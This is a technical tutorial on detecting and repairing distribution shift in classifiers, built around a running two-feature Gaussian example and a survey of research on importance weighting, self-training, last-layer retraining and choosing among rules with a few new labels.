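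The researchers then tested the models on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting, which the models should have rejected. One cluster of models scored close to 0%, another scored high, and a small third group seemed to use only the first bracket. Models with a single layer never learned the nesting rule. With two or three layers, the result depended on the training settings and the random seed. The models that scored near 0% consistently applied the counting rule, much as a classifier that uses only the second feature scores 0% on the reversed test set.

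Retraining with new seeds would not expose the problem in the running example, because the standard fitting methods all produce nearly the same line. D'Amour and colleagues treat differences between retrained models as a conservative indicator of underspecification, which can be present even when the models agree.

A more direct method is to count how often two rules that both fit the training data disagree on the new inputs, which requires no labels. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call this frequency the mix rate in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, and propose a way to search for the competing rules. For the signs of the two features, the mix rate is nearly 100% on the rotated and reversed sets and 50% on the offset and faded sets.

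### The swapped test set

The swapped test set has the same inputs as the training data, with the two labels exchanged, so the point (4, 12), which was positive, is now negative. The fitted classifier scores 0%, and so does every other rule that fitted the training data, to within a few points in 100,000. The mix rate is practically zero, so the labelling rule has changed, and a better choice among the rules that fitted the training data would not have helped.

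The errors look the same as on the reversed test set, but the inputs differ. The reversed points lie around (4, −12) and (−4, 12), each 8 standard deviations from the nearest training mean, while the swapped points lie exactly where the training points were.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Unfamiliar inputs show that the classifier is extrapolating, but they don't show which labels are correct. Without labels, the rotated points around (12, −4) could be positive, if the true rule is the sign of x₁, or negative, if it is the sign of x₂. Under either rule, the training data would look almost the same, the rule would stay the same after the shift, and some linear classifier would be accurate on both distributions. Any classifier that is right about a rotated point under one rule is wrong about it under the other, so its two error rates add up to almost 100%, and at least one must be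 about 50% or more.

This is the idea behind the impossibility results of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They study a learner that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, but no labels from the test distribution. They examine three assumptions:

- The two input distributions are close. The measure of distance is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any region where two rules of the chosen type disagree.
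- Some rule of the chosen type has a low error on both distributions.
- The shift is covariate.

Covariate shift together with either one of the other assumptions is not enough. In both cases, the theorem gives a pair of input distributions on which any learner can fail, however large the samples. For each learner and choice of sample sizes, some labelling function satisfies the assumptions but gives the learner an error of at least 50% with probability at least one half. The proof uses two labelling functions that agree on every training input and disagree on every test input. The result covers linear rules without an offset, the type used in the running example. It also covers learners that use importance weights, which give training points more influence if they resemble the test inputs.

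On the rotated set, the shift is covariate and a rule that uses only the first feature has a low error on both distributions, but the distributions are far apart. The region where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs contains almost none of the training points and almost all the rotated ones, so the distance is close to its maximum of 2. On the swapped set, the distance is zero, but no rule is accurate on both distributions, because the two error rates of any rule add up to 100%.

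If the training and test distributions are close and a single rule is accurate on both, then any rule with low training error also has low test error, with or without covariate shift. Its test error exceeds its training error by at most the distance between the two distributions plus the smallest combined error that any single rule achieves on them.

One of the paper's examples shows why the covariate shift assumption is weak. Points are evenly spaced on a line, with the odd-numbered ones as negative training points and the even-numbered ones as positive test points. No input occurs in both sets, so no input has changed its label and the shift is technically covariate. But a rule with a single threshold can barely separate the two sets of inputs, and their labels are opposite, nearly as on the swapped set. Test inputs with continuous features also almost never repeat a training input exactly,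 so any check for a changed rule has to assume that neighbouring inputs usually have the same label.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under the stronger assumption that a rule from a small, known class fits the test data perfectly. They also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled.

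These theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, but a learner may still succeed on a particular task or by using new labels. If the only candidate rules are the signs of the two features, one correct label at (12, −4) decides between them.

### Which question to put to a person

The kind of data gives a first hint. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that input shifts are common in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, while changes in the labelling rule are common in tabular data, where important variables are often missing.

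The next step is to check how familiar the new inputs are. Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and they compare the labelling rules only on inputs that this classifier cannot confidently place. In the running example, it would separate the four moved sets from the training inputs almost perfectly, but it would do no better than chance on the swapped set. The classifier has to be flexible because the rotated, faded and reversed inputs are all symmetric around zero, like the training inputs, so a logistic regression would learn weights of zero and miss the change. If many new labels are already available, *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers formal tests for a change in the inputs, in the labels or in the relation between them.

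When the new inputs hardly overlap with the old ones, existing labels cannot show whether the rule has changed. Asking a person what label an old input should have now can show this, because people can judge inputs that the new distribution no longer produces. The person should not see the old label, and should answer for the place and time in which the classifier will be used. For the names of soft drinks, that means asking someone in the new region.

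When asked about the training point (4, 12), the person answers "positive" on all four moved test sets, which matches its training label. If the person confirms old labels but the classifier fails on new inputs, the training data never pinned down the rule. On the swapped set the person answers "negative", so the rule has changed. Questions about new inputs alone would not distinguish the swapped set from the reversed one, because the person would contradict the classifier every time in both.

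A few questions are enough to detect a complete swap. If the person makes a mistake one time in ten, independently each time, the majority of five answers is wrong in less than 1% of cases. A partial change is easier to miss. If the rule has changed for a tenth of the old inputs, a random sample needs 29 examples to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. Starting with the old examples that most resemble the new inputs is more efficient.

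If the labelling rule has changed, the old labels have to be discarded. Suppose someone adds 100 labelled points from the swapped set to 10,000 old ones. The old labels contradict the new ones at the same inputs and outnumber them, so the refitted classifier keeps predicting the old labels. A classifier trained on only the 100 new points would be almost perfect on the swapped set. The old inputs can still be relabelled.

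If the rule was never pinned down, the old labels are still correct and should stay in the training set. A classifier trained only on the rotated set has weights proportional to (3, −1) and scores nearly 100% on that set but 50% on the original distribution. The maximum-margin classifier for both sets has weights close to (2, 1), which put every class mean about 9 standard deviations from the decision boundary, on the correct side.

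Cai and colleagues saw a similar coverage gap when they trained an employment model only on people aged up to 25. It scored 66% on the general population, while a model fitted to more examples from all ages scored 73%. If a person confirms the old labels in some regions and rejects them in others, the confirmed labels stay in the training set, and the rejected ones need replacing before anyone refits the classifier.

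## What can be repaired without asking a person

Before asking a person anything, most developers try methods that use only data. They can collect more training data, reweight it, inspect the unlabelled test inputs, or let the classifier train on its own predictions. In the running example, these methods can repair the offset and faded test sets but don't help with the swapped set. They can repair the rotated and reversed sets only if the shift happened gradually and someone kept inputs from the intermediate stages.

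### More training data

The signs of the two features disagree on about one in 31,600 training points. A sample needs about 95,000 points to have a 95% chance of containing such an exception. Suppose a sample contains one at (−0.2, 12). The point comes from the positive cloud, but its first feature is negative, so its correct label is negative. A linear rule without an offset classifies this point correctly only if the second weight is less than a sixtieth of the first. The maximum-margin classifier for this sample would therefore have weights close to (1, 0) and would be accurate on all four moved test sets.

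A single exception can therefore overturn the ratio of 1 to 3, but only with some fitting methods. Linear discriminant analysis works from class averages, which one point in tens of thousands barely moves. Gradient descent on the logistic loss does respond, but by a rough calculation it needs about 200,000 steps before accuracy on the reversed set passes 50%. Someone cleaning the data might also delete the exception as a labelling error. And if the first feature's class means were at plus and minus 8, an exception would occur about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ draws, so a dataset would almost certainly not contain one.

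Extra data from the same distribution mostly land where the classifier already does well. Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, trained common classifiers on 20,000 points from a round Gaussian cloud, then tested them after moving, stretching or tilting the cloud. The models were strongly biased towards the regions where training points were dense. With four features, performance fell by more than 25% in most cases. Language models trained on preference pairs have a similar limit when the added pairs resemble the existing ones.

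### Reweighting the training data

Importance weighting uses the training data to estimate the loss on the test data. It multiplies the loss on each training point x by p_test(x) / p_train(x), the density of test inputs at x divided by the density of training inputs there. On average, the weighted training loss equals the test loss if the shift is covariate and the training distribution covers all the test inputs.

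Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that with large samples, weighting by this ratio is best if the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot express the true relation between inputs and labels. If the model can express that relation, equal weights are best. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that even with limited samples, under certain conditions, no method beats ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor when the model is well specified.

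A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and importance weights influence where. A classifier that separates the training data perfectly makes no errors on those data for the weights to move.

#### Why the effect fades on separable data

For a correctly classified point with a high score s, the logistic loss is close to e^(−s). An importance weight of c changes this to c·e^(−s), which is the same as lowering the score by ln c. Under gradient descent on separable data, scores grow without limit, so this fixed reduction matters less and less. Soudry and colleagues write the classifier's weight vector after t steps as ŵ ln t + ρ(t), where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction. Importance weights affect only ρ(t), which stays bounded for almost all datasets.

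*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains the same result without calculus. Giving a point an importance weight of 5 is equivalent to including five copies of it, and copies don't change which points are nearest to the boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that importance weights within any fixed bounds change only the speed of convergence, not the limit.

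Deep networks behave similarly. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 17 different weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weighting changed the predictions early in training, but its effect had mostly disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Each weighting was trained with nine random seeds, and the majority vote was taken as its label. For the average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the label. Among networks with the same weighting but different seeds, 78% agreed on average. A weight of 256 lowers a score by only 5.5, which helps to explain the result.

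A penalty on large network weights stops the scores from growing, and in Byrd and Lipton's experiments it restored part of the effect of importance weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. With the penalty, however, the effect of an importance weight depends on the penalty's strength, and nobody has a clear rule for choosing the two together.

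Wang and colleagues instead blame the exponential tail of the usual losses. They propose a loss that decays like 1/s^α for some positive α. An importance weight of c divides the score by c^(1/α) instead of subtracting a constant, so its effect lasts however large the scores become. This loss gave up to 9% higher accuracy than the usual loss with importance weights in tests on photographs of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats, and photographs of faces, with a spurious link between hair colour and gender. In both datasets only the proportions changed between training and testing, and even the smallest group of faces had 33 training images to reweight.

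#### Importance weights in the running example

The importance weight is about 10⁶⁹ at (12, −4), the centre of the rotated positive class, but no training point lies anywhere near there. The training points have tiny and extremely unequal weights. In a sample of 10,000, the largest weight is typically about 20 times the next largest. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the equivalent number of equally weighted points, and here it is usually between one and two.

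*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) warns that weighting may fail when the effective sample size is small. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains why for bounded losses, where the average squared weight controls both the variance of the weighted loss and the effective sample size. The 2020 paper recommends selecting features before weighting. Dropping the second feature would make every importance weight equal to 1 on the offset, faded and reversed sets, but this requires knowing which feature to drop, and someone who knew that would not need the weights.

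When a penalty or a slowly decaying loss makes the importance weights affect the fit, the fitted line follows the one or two training points with the largest weights. In the positive class, the most heavily weighted point usually lies near (5.8, 8.4) or near (0.4, 10.2), with equal probability. A line fitted to the first scores close to 100% on the rotated set, and a line fitted to the second scores close to 0%.

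This coin toss comes from a symmetry in the data. Reflecting the plane in the line through the origin and (4, 12) maps the training clouds onto themselves with the same labels, but swaps the two rotated clouds. Any method that treats all directions alike is therefore as likely to be wrong about the rotated set as right, unless the training data include an exception such as (−0.2, 12). A method that prefers to use as few features as possible does not treat all directions alike, but it would pick the second feature, which has the wider gap, and score 0%.

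### What unlabelled test inputs reveal

Unlabelled test inputs can at least show that something has changed. The table shows what a person would see after running the fitted classifier on each test set. Distances from the decision boundary are averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Data | Share predicted positive | Average distance from the boundary | Features whose own distribution has changed |
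|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 12.6 | |
| Rotated | 50% | 0.8 | both |
| Offset | 100% | 22.8 | second |
| Faded | 50% | 1.4 | second |
| Reversed | 50% | 10.1 | neither |
| Swapped | 50% | 12.6 | neither |

The offset set is the easiest to spot because the classifier assigns every point in it to the same class. On the rotated set, scores cluster around zero, whereas in a training sample of 10,000 even the closest point is usually more than eight standard deviations from the boundary.

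Predictions on the reversed set are confident and evenly split, and each feature has the same distribution as in training. Checking one feature at a time would therefore miss the change in the correlation between the features, from 0.97 to −0.97. The scores show the change because they combine both features. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores is 0.40, and about 30 test inputs are enough to detect it.

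Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such checks on images of digits and objects. The most successful approach ran statistical tests on the outputs of a classifier already trained on the original task. They point out that a shift can leave those outputs unchanged, though they expect this to be very rare unless someone is attacking the system. In the running example, this would require the positive class to move to (4, −14⅔) and the negative class to the opposite point. The two classes would then swap scores, so the overall distribution of scores would be the same as in training, but accuracy would be 0%.

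None of these signs measures accuracy, and the swapped set produces none of them. Scores are low on the faded set, where accuracy is 90%, and high on the reversed set, where it is 0%. Rabanser and colleagues note that many shifts are harmless and that nobody can compute the test error without labels. To judge the damage, they suggest labelling the inputs that look most typical of the new distribution.

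#### Recentring and clustering

An offset is the only large failure here that can be repaired with almost nothing but unlabelled inputs. Subtracting the average test input, (0, 24), moves both classes back to their training positions, and the fitted classifier scores 100% again. This relies on the class proportions staying roughly equal. If 90% of the test points were positive, the average would lie close to the positive class, but accuracy after recentring would still be about 99%. At 99% positive, it would fall to about 60%.

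Clustering also separates the two groups on all five test sets, since their centres are always at least eight standard deviations apart, but it doesn't show which group is which class. If the fitted classifier names each group by majority vote, the names are right on the faded set, wrong on the reversed set and no better than chance on the rotated set. A single correct label would be enough to name both groups.

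### Self-training after an abrupt shift

In self-training, a classifier labels new inputs, and the developer refits it to these pseudo-labels as if they were correct. The developer can repeat this any number of times. Self-training can improve a classifier that is already mostly correct, but it has no way to detect wrong pseudo-labels.

On the rotated set, the half of each cloud with positive scores receives positive pseudo-labels, and refitting to them gives the same line again. On the reversed set, the pseudo-labels separate the clouds perfectly but with the labels swapped. The refitted weights are proportional to (−1, 3), and accuracy stays at 0%. On the offset set, every pseudo-label is positive, so the refitted classifier predicts "positive" for everything.

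Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove that self-training directly on the shifted data can fail even when some linear rule separates the classes at every stage of the shift. In their example, a classifier with no loss on the training data gets every test point wrong after two moderate steps, and self-training directly on the final data does not help. In their experiment with 100 features and two Gaussian classes whose means and spreads changed over time, the original classifier scored 47.7% on the final data, and self-training on those data raised this only to 49.6%.

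### Self-training on a gradual shift

Kumar and colleagues obtained 98.8% in the same experiment by self-training on unlabelled data from ten intermediate stages, one after another. At each stage the shift was small enough for the current classifier to label most points correctly.

In the running example, the training means can reach the rotated means in nine clockwise steps of 10 degrees. The table shows what happens to the fitted classifier if nobody updates it.

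| Degrees turned | Positive mean | Distance from the boundary | Accuracy without updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 12) | 12.6 | 100% |
| 30 | (9.5, 8.4) | 11.0 | 100% |
| 60 | (12.4, 2.5) | 6.3 | 100% |
| 70 | (12.6, 0.3) | 4.3 | 99.999% |
| 80 | (12.5, −1.9) | 2.2 | 98.6% |
| 90 | (12, −4) | 0 | 50% |

Nearly all the loss in accuracy comes in the last ten degrees. Someone monitoring only accuracy would get almost no warning, even though the average distance from the decision boundary would have been falling for a long time.

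Updating the classifier after every step keeps it within 10 degrees of alignment with the data. When the next data arrive, the class means are still 12.5 standard deviations from its boundary, so almost all the pseudo-labels are correct. Refitting turns the weights by another 10 degrees. After nine rounds the weights are proportional to (3, −1), and the classifier scores nearly 100% on the rotated set.

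These steps satisfy the conditions of a theorem by Kumar and colleagues about round Gaussian classes with opposite means. If the means always stay at least a distance B from zero and move by at most B/4 per step, gradual self-training recovers the best rule at every stage, given unlimited unlabelled data and a good start. Here B is 12.6, so the means may move by up to 3.2 per step, and a 10-degree turn moves them by 2.2. The means must stay away from zero because otherwise the classes could pass through each other between two stages, and nobody could tell from unlabelled data whether they had swapped places or stayed where they were.

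The same theorem covers a gradual reversal. Moving the positive mean straight down from (4, 12) to (4, −12) brings it within 4 of the origin, so each step can be at most 1 long and the full move takes at least 24 steps.

However, gradual self-training tracks the clouds rather than the labelling rule. If the training clouds turned 90 degrees anticlockwise instead, they would finish in the same two places, but the cloud that started as positive would end at (−12, 4), where the correct label is negative. Self-training would keep each cloud's original label and score 0%. Anyone using this method has to assume that no cloud's correct label changes as it moves.

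#### Conditions in practice

Kumar and colleagues tested networks on recognising handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees and on classifying students by gender in American school portraits from 1905 to 1973.

| Training method | Gaussian data | Turned digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final data | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
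| Self-training on all stages pooled | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training stage by stage | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The gain was much smaller on the portraits, where the shift was real and took place over decades, than on the constructed data. Regularisation was also important, because without it a classifier can fit its pseudo-labels better by scaling up its weights, which changes none of its predictions. In a separate comparison on the digits, removing regularisation lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 45.8%, and using the predicted probabilities as pseudo-labels instead of definite classes lowered it to 44.1%. Adding more data did little to close the gap between regularised and unregularised training.

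Stage-by-stage training needs the inputs themselves to change gradually. It reached only 33.5% accuracy when the researchers mixed a growing share of fully rotated digits in with digits at their original angles. Errors can also build up across stages. Without the Gaussian assumption, the guarantee allows the loss to grow by a constant factor at each stage, and Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which it does grow exponentially.

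### When self-training sheds a spurious feature

The faded set needs no intermediate stages, because the fitted classifier already classifies about 90% of it correctly. With unlimited test inputs, repeatedly refitting the weights to the pseudo-labels by least squares reduces the ratio of the second weight to the first from 3 to 1.8, then to 0.4 and then almost to zero. Accuracy rises to 97.6% after one round and 99.99% after two.

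*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves a general result for spurious features that are Gaussian and unrelated to the label in the new data. The core features must form well-separated groups without sharp peaks or isolated clumps, and the starting classifier must be reasonably accurate and confident. When the weight vector is scaled to length 1, its core part must have a length of at least 0.5, and its spurious part must add little variance to the score (a limit of 0.03 is sufficient, for example). The fitted classifier has a core weight of 0.32 and a spurious variance of 0.9, so the theorem does not cover it. However, the conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and the calculation above succeeds without them.

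Chen and colleagues also show how self-training can make a classifier worse. If a classifier ignores the core feature entirely, increasing the spurious weight pushes every point further from the boundary and makes the predictions more confident. Something similar happens in a variant of the faded set where the second feature's values stay near 12 and −12 but are assigned at random. The fitted classifier would follow the second feature and score 50%. One round of self-training by least squares would remove practically all the weight on the first feature, the one the classifier needs.

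Their experiments support this. A network learned to predict gender from photographs of celebrities in which hair colour matched gender perfectly. Self-training on unlabelled photographs without this link raised its accuracy from 81% to 88%. With coloured digits, self-training raised accuracy from 82% to 91% when colour and digit had a 95% match in training, but lowered it from 72% to 67% when the match was 97%. Without labels, a developer would find it hard to tell whether their network was starting at 82% or 72%.

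### Adaptation at test time

Test-time adaptation applies these ideas while a model is in use. A common method, entropy minimisation, adjusts the model on incoming inputs so that its predictions become more confident. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is equivalent to a form of self-training that updates the pseudo-labels after every step.

A model can become more confident without improving any prediction. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two such shortcuts, inflating all the scores and pushing every input towards one dominant class. In a linear classifier, multiplying the weights by ten does the first, and adding a large offset does the second. The paper also finds that weaker starting models are more likely to collapse, which is consistent with the results on coloured digits.

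Two papers trace the collapse to damage present before adaptation starts. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) shows that a shift in medical images can merge the clusters of different classes, after which entropy minimisation reinforces the wrong groups. The rotated set is an extreme case, because its two clouds overlap exactly in the fitted classifier's scores. *CAMA* (2026) proves that, in models that link images with text, corrupted images compress the features and bias the predictions, and that entropy minimisation amplifies this bias until the predictions collapse.

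*CAMA* combines the push for confidence with a term that discourages the model from assigning everything to the same class. This prevented collapse wherever entropy minimisation had caused it, and beat earlier methods on all but one combination of model and benchmark. Too much weight on confidence brings the collapse back, and too much on the other term hinders adaptation. Such a term could help on the offset set, where the fitted classifier predicts only one class. On the reversed set, the predictions are already confident and evenly divided between the classes, so neither part of the objective would push the classifier to change them.

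## Labelling a few examples from the new distribution

One correct label at (12, −4) can repair the classifier on the rotated test set. A developer can add the labelled point to the training data and refit the classifier, use the label to name a group that clustering has already found, or use it to choose among rules that all fit the training data. Each use needs something besides the label, and each can fail on data where another succeeds.

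### Retraining with one new label

Suppose a person labels the point (12, −4), the centre of the rotated positive class, as positive. A developer then fits a maximum-margin classifier to the training data and this extra point. To keep the arithmetic short, let the two class means stand for the training clouds. The negative mean mirrors the positive one, so without an offset only the scores at (4, 12) and (12, −4) matter. The fitted classifier scores 40 at (4, 12) and 0 at (12, −4). Turning the weights towards (12, −4) raises the lower score and eventually reduces the higher one, so the margin is widest when the two are equal:

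4w₁ + 12w₂ = 12w₁ − 4w₂, which gives w₁ = 2w₂.

The new weights are proportional to (2, 1). With these weights, both points score 20, so they lie 20/√5 ≈ 8.9 standard deviations from the boundary. Allowing an offset gives the same boundary. Accuracy on the rotated set rises from 50% to almost 100%, but the same rule fails on the reversed set.

The spread of the clouds changes this result a little. In a sample of 10,000 training points, the points nearest the boundary lie almost four standard deviations closer to it than their class mean does, whereas there is only one newly labelled point. Balancing the two distances then gives weights close to (5, 4). With these weights, the rotated means are still 6.9 standard deviations from the boundary. Labels from all over the rotated clouds would bring the ratio of the weights close to (2, 1).

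A single label has this much influence on a maximum-margin fit whether or not the label is right. If the person mislabels (12, −4) as negative, the same calculation gives weights of (−1, 2). These weights still separate the training classes, but accuracy on the rotated set falls to 0%.

### Why logistic regression may barely move

Logistic regression would eventually reach the maximum-margin line, but developers usually stop training long before that. Gradient descent follows the average gradient over all 10,001 points, so the new point barely affects the first step, which still points almost exactly along (4, 12). After that, the new point has a far higher loss than a typical old point, but its weight in the average is still only 1 in 10,001, so each step does little to fit it.

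The table gives a rough calculation for weights that start at zero and a step size of 0.1.

| Training steps | Accuracy on the rotated set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | over 99% |

With 100 labelled points from the rotated set instead of one, training passes 99% accuracy in about 100 steps. Counting a single label 10,000 times has a similar effect. The first step then points along the average of (4, 12) and (12, −4), which is (8, 4), the same direction as (2, 1). Weighting a label this way loses its influence in very long training runs on separable data, but this isn't a problem if training stops early.

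In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training had not converged to the maximum-margin solution even after they retrained the final layers of image and language networks for ten times the usual number of steps. In the worst case, the distance to that solution shrinks only as (log log t)/log t, where t is the number of steps. A developer who relies on one or two new labels should therefore give them extra weight or use a solver that computes the maximum-margin line directly.

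### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier whose inputs are features computed by the earlier layers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a method called deep feature reweighting, which keeps the earlier layers fixed and fits a new last layer to a small balanced set. In a balanced set, every group, or combination of label and spurious feature, is equally common. The training set of Waterbirds, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, is unbalanced, with 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 images in its four groups.

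The table shows accuracy before and after retraining. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
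| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature usually predicts the right label. Kirichenko and colleagues also list results for Group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss and needs group labels for the whole training set. Its worst-group accuracies were between 1.5 points lower and 3 points higher than those of last-layer retraining. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a whole network with Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 51.6% to 73.8%, and that last-layer retraining raised it further.

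The method works when the earlier layers already represent the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird matched in every image. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but it reached 94% on the same birds against a plain grey background. The network had learned to recognise the birds but overweighted the background, much as the fitted classifier overweights its second feature.

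In other cases, retraining the last layer is not enough. In one experiment, the core feature was a photograph of a car or truck, and the spurious feature was a simple digit that always matched it in training. The retrained layer could not recover the core feature with high accuracy. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

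#### How much balance matters

Later work had reported gains from retraining the last layer even on held-out data as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately in the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Training the whole network once on data with the better ratio gave similar results. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the larger share of examples that contradict the spurious feature, and retraining the last layer takes little compute. Finding those examples takes more work than ordinary labelling, since someone has to record the background as well as the bird.

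The groups don't need to be exactly balanced, though. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the best linear rule for 117,649 mixtures of four Gaussian groups. Perfect balance gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the groups, and a tenth of the mixtures reached at least 91.8%. The mixture matters even less when both features separate the classes more widely. In the running example, if 1% of unlimited training data came from the reversed distribution, the best linear rule would have weights of about (1, 0.05) and would score 99.97% on the reversed set. A person collecting labels can therefore stop well before the groups are equal, provided the fitting method makes full use of the rare groups.

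### Naming groups that unlabelled data reveal

Retraining uses the newly labelled example as one more training point. If clustering has already separated the two classes, the label is needed only to tell which cluster is which class.

Castelli and Cover analysed this situation in 1995. According to *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, they assume that each example's label is drawn first and its features are then drawn from that class's distribution. They also assume that the mixture is identifiable, meaning that only one pair of class distributions could have produced the unlabelled data. With enough unlabelled data, both distributions are then known, and labels are needed only to tell which distribution belongs to which class.

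Labels have exponential value in this setting, because the probability of choosing the wrong names shrinks by a constant factor with each label. For two equally large classes with densities f₁ and f₂, this probability is at most Bⁿ after n correct labels, where

B = ∫ √(f₁(x) f₂(x)) dx

measures how much the classes overlap. For two round clouds with unit variance and centres a distance d apart, B = e^(−d²/8). If the centres are two standard deviations apart, B is about 0.61, so ten labels reduce the bound to 0.7%. The rotated clouds are 25.3 standard deviations apart and B is e^(−80). A single correct label is enough.

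#### A majority vote over unreliable labels

With clouds so far apart, the main risk is that the person makes a mistake. Suppose each label is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the developer names the groups by a majority vote of five labels. The vote goes wrong if three, four or five labels are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.058.

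So the names are wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single label.

| Labels | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 7 | 3.3% |
| 11 | 1.2% |
| 21 | 0.1% |

There is a 67% chance that at least one of the five labels is wrong. One wrong label can turn the boundary of a maximum-margin fit the wrong way, but the vote can still be right when two labels are wrong. The calculation does not cover systematic errors, which recur from one label to the next.

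#### Where naming groups breaks down

The groups may not match the classes. In the test set where the first feature still determines the label but the second is near 12 or −12 at random, the data form four clouds. A method that looks for two groups would separate them by the second feature, because the gap there is wider. Half of each group would be positive, so accuracy would be 50% however the groups were labelled. Looking for four groups would solve this, but each group would then need its own label.

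The number of labels needed also grows with the number of classes. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) points out that Castelli and Cover's argument no longer applies with more than two classes, because the learner has to match each class name to the right group. With ten equally large groups, nine labels are enough if each comes from a different group, because the tenth group can be named by elimination. If the points are chosen at random, it takes about 19 labels on average to cover nine groups.

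### Choosing between rules that fit the training data

A label can also be used to choose between finished classifiers. If one classifier uses the sign of the first feature and another uses the sign of the second, they disagree at (12, −4), so a correct label there rules one of them out. In a deep network, nobody has a list of such rules to choose from, so someone has to find them first.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method called DivDis for this. It uses one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Training combines three terms:

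1. Every head fits the labels of the training data.
2. On unlabelled test inputs, the loss penalises the mutual information between the heads' predictions. Mutual information measures how much one prediction reveals about another, and it is zero when they are statistically independent.
3. An optional term keeps the share of each class in a head's predictions close to an expected value, so that no head assigns every test input to the same class.

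After training, a person labels the test inputs on which the heads' predictions differ most. The developer then keeps the head whose predictions match the most labels.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA whose training data contained no exceptions to the spurious correlation. With four labels from the new distribution, it achieved higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training or last-layer retraining with 128 labels. This result also depended on how DivDis trains, because labels can only select a good rule if training has produced one. When the researchers trained separate networks in the ordinary way and used labels to choose the better one, worst-group accuracy on the altered Waterbirds was 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis.

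DivDis also exceeded 75% accuracy on images combining a digit with a photograph of a vehicle, where the digit and vehicle always matched in training. The existing methods in the comparison did no better than chance. DivDis has an advantage over last-layer retraining here because encouraging different predictions can change the features themselves.

The results were weaker on the standard version of CelebA, which contains some exceptions. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, while an earlier method reached 81.1% when its settings were tuned on group labels and 40.6% when they were not. People who already have group labels may therefore do better with a method that uses them directly.

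#### How often should the rules disagree?

Independent predictions are a sensible target only if the intended rules are independent on the new data. With balanced classes, this means the mix rate, the share of inputs on which the rules disagree, is 50%. The signs of the two features meet this condition on the faded test set. On the rotated set, the signs always disagree, so each determines the other. Their mutual information is as high as possible, and DivDis would therefore penalise the pair it should find.

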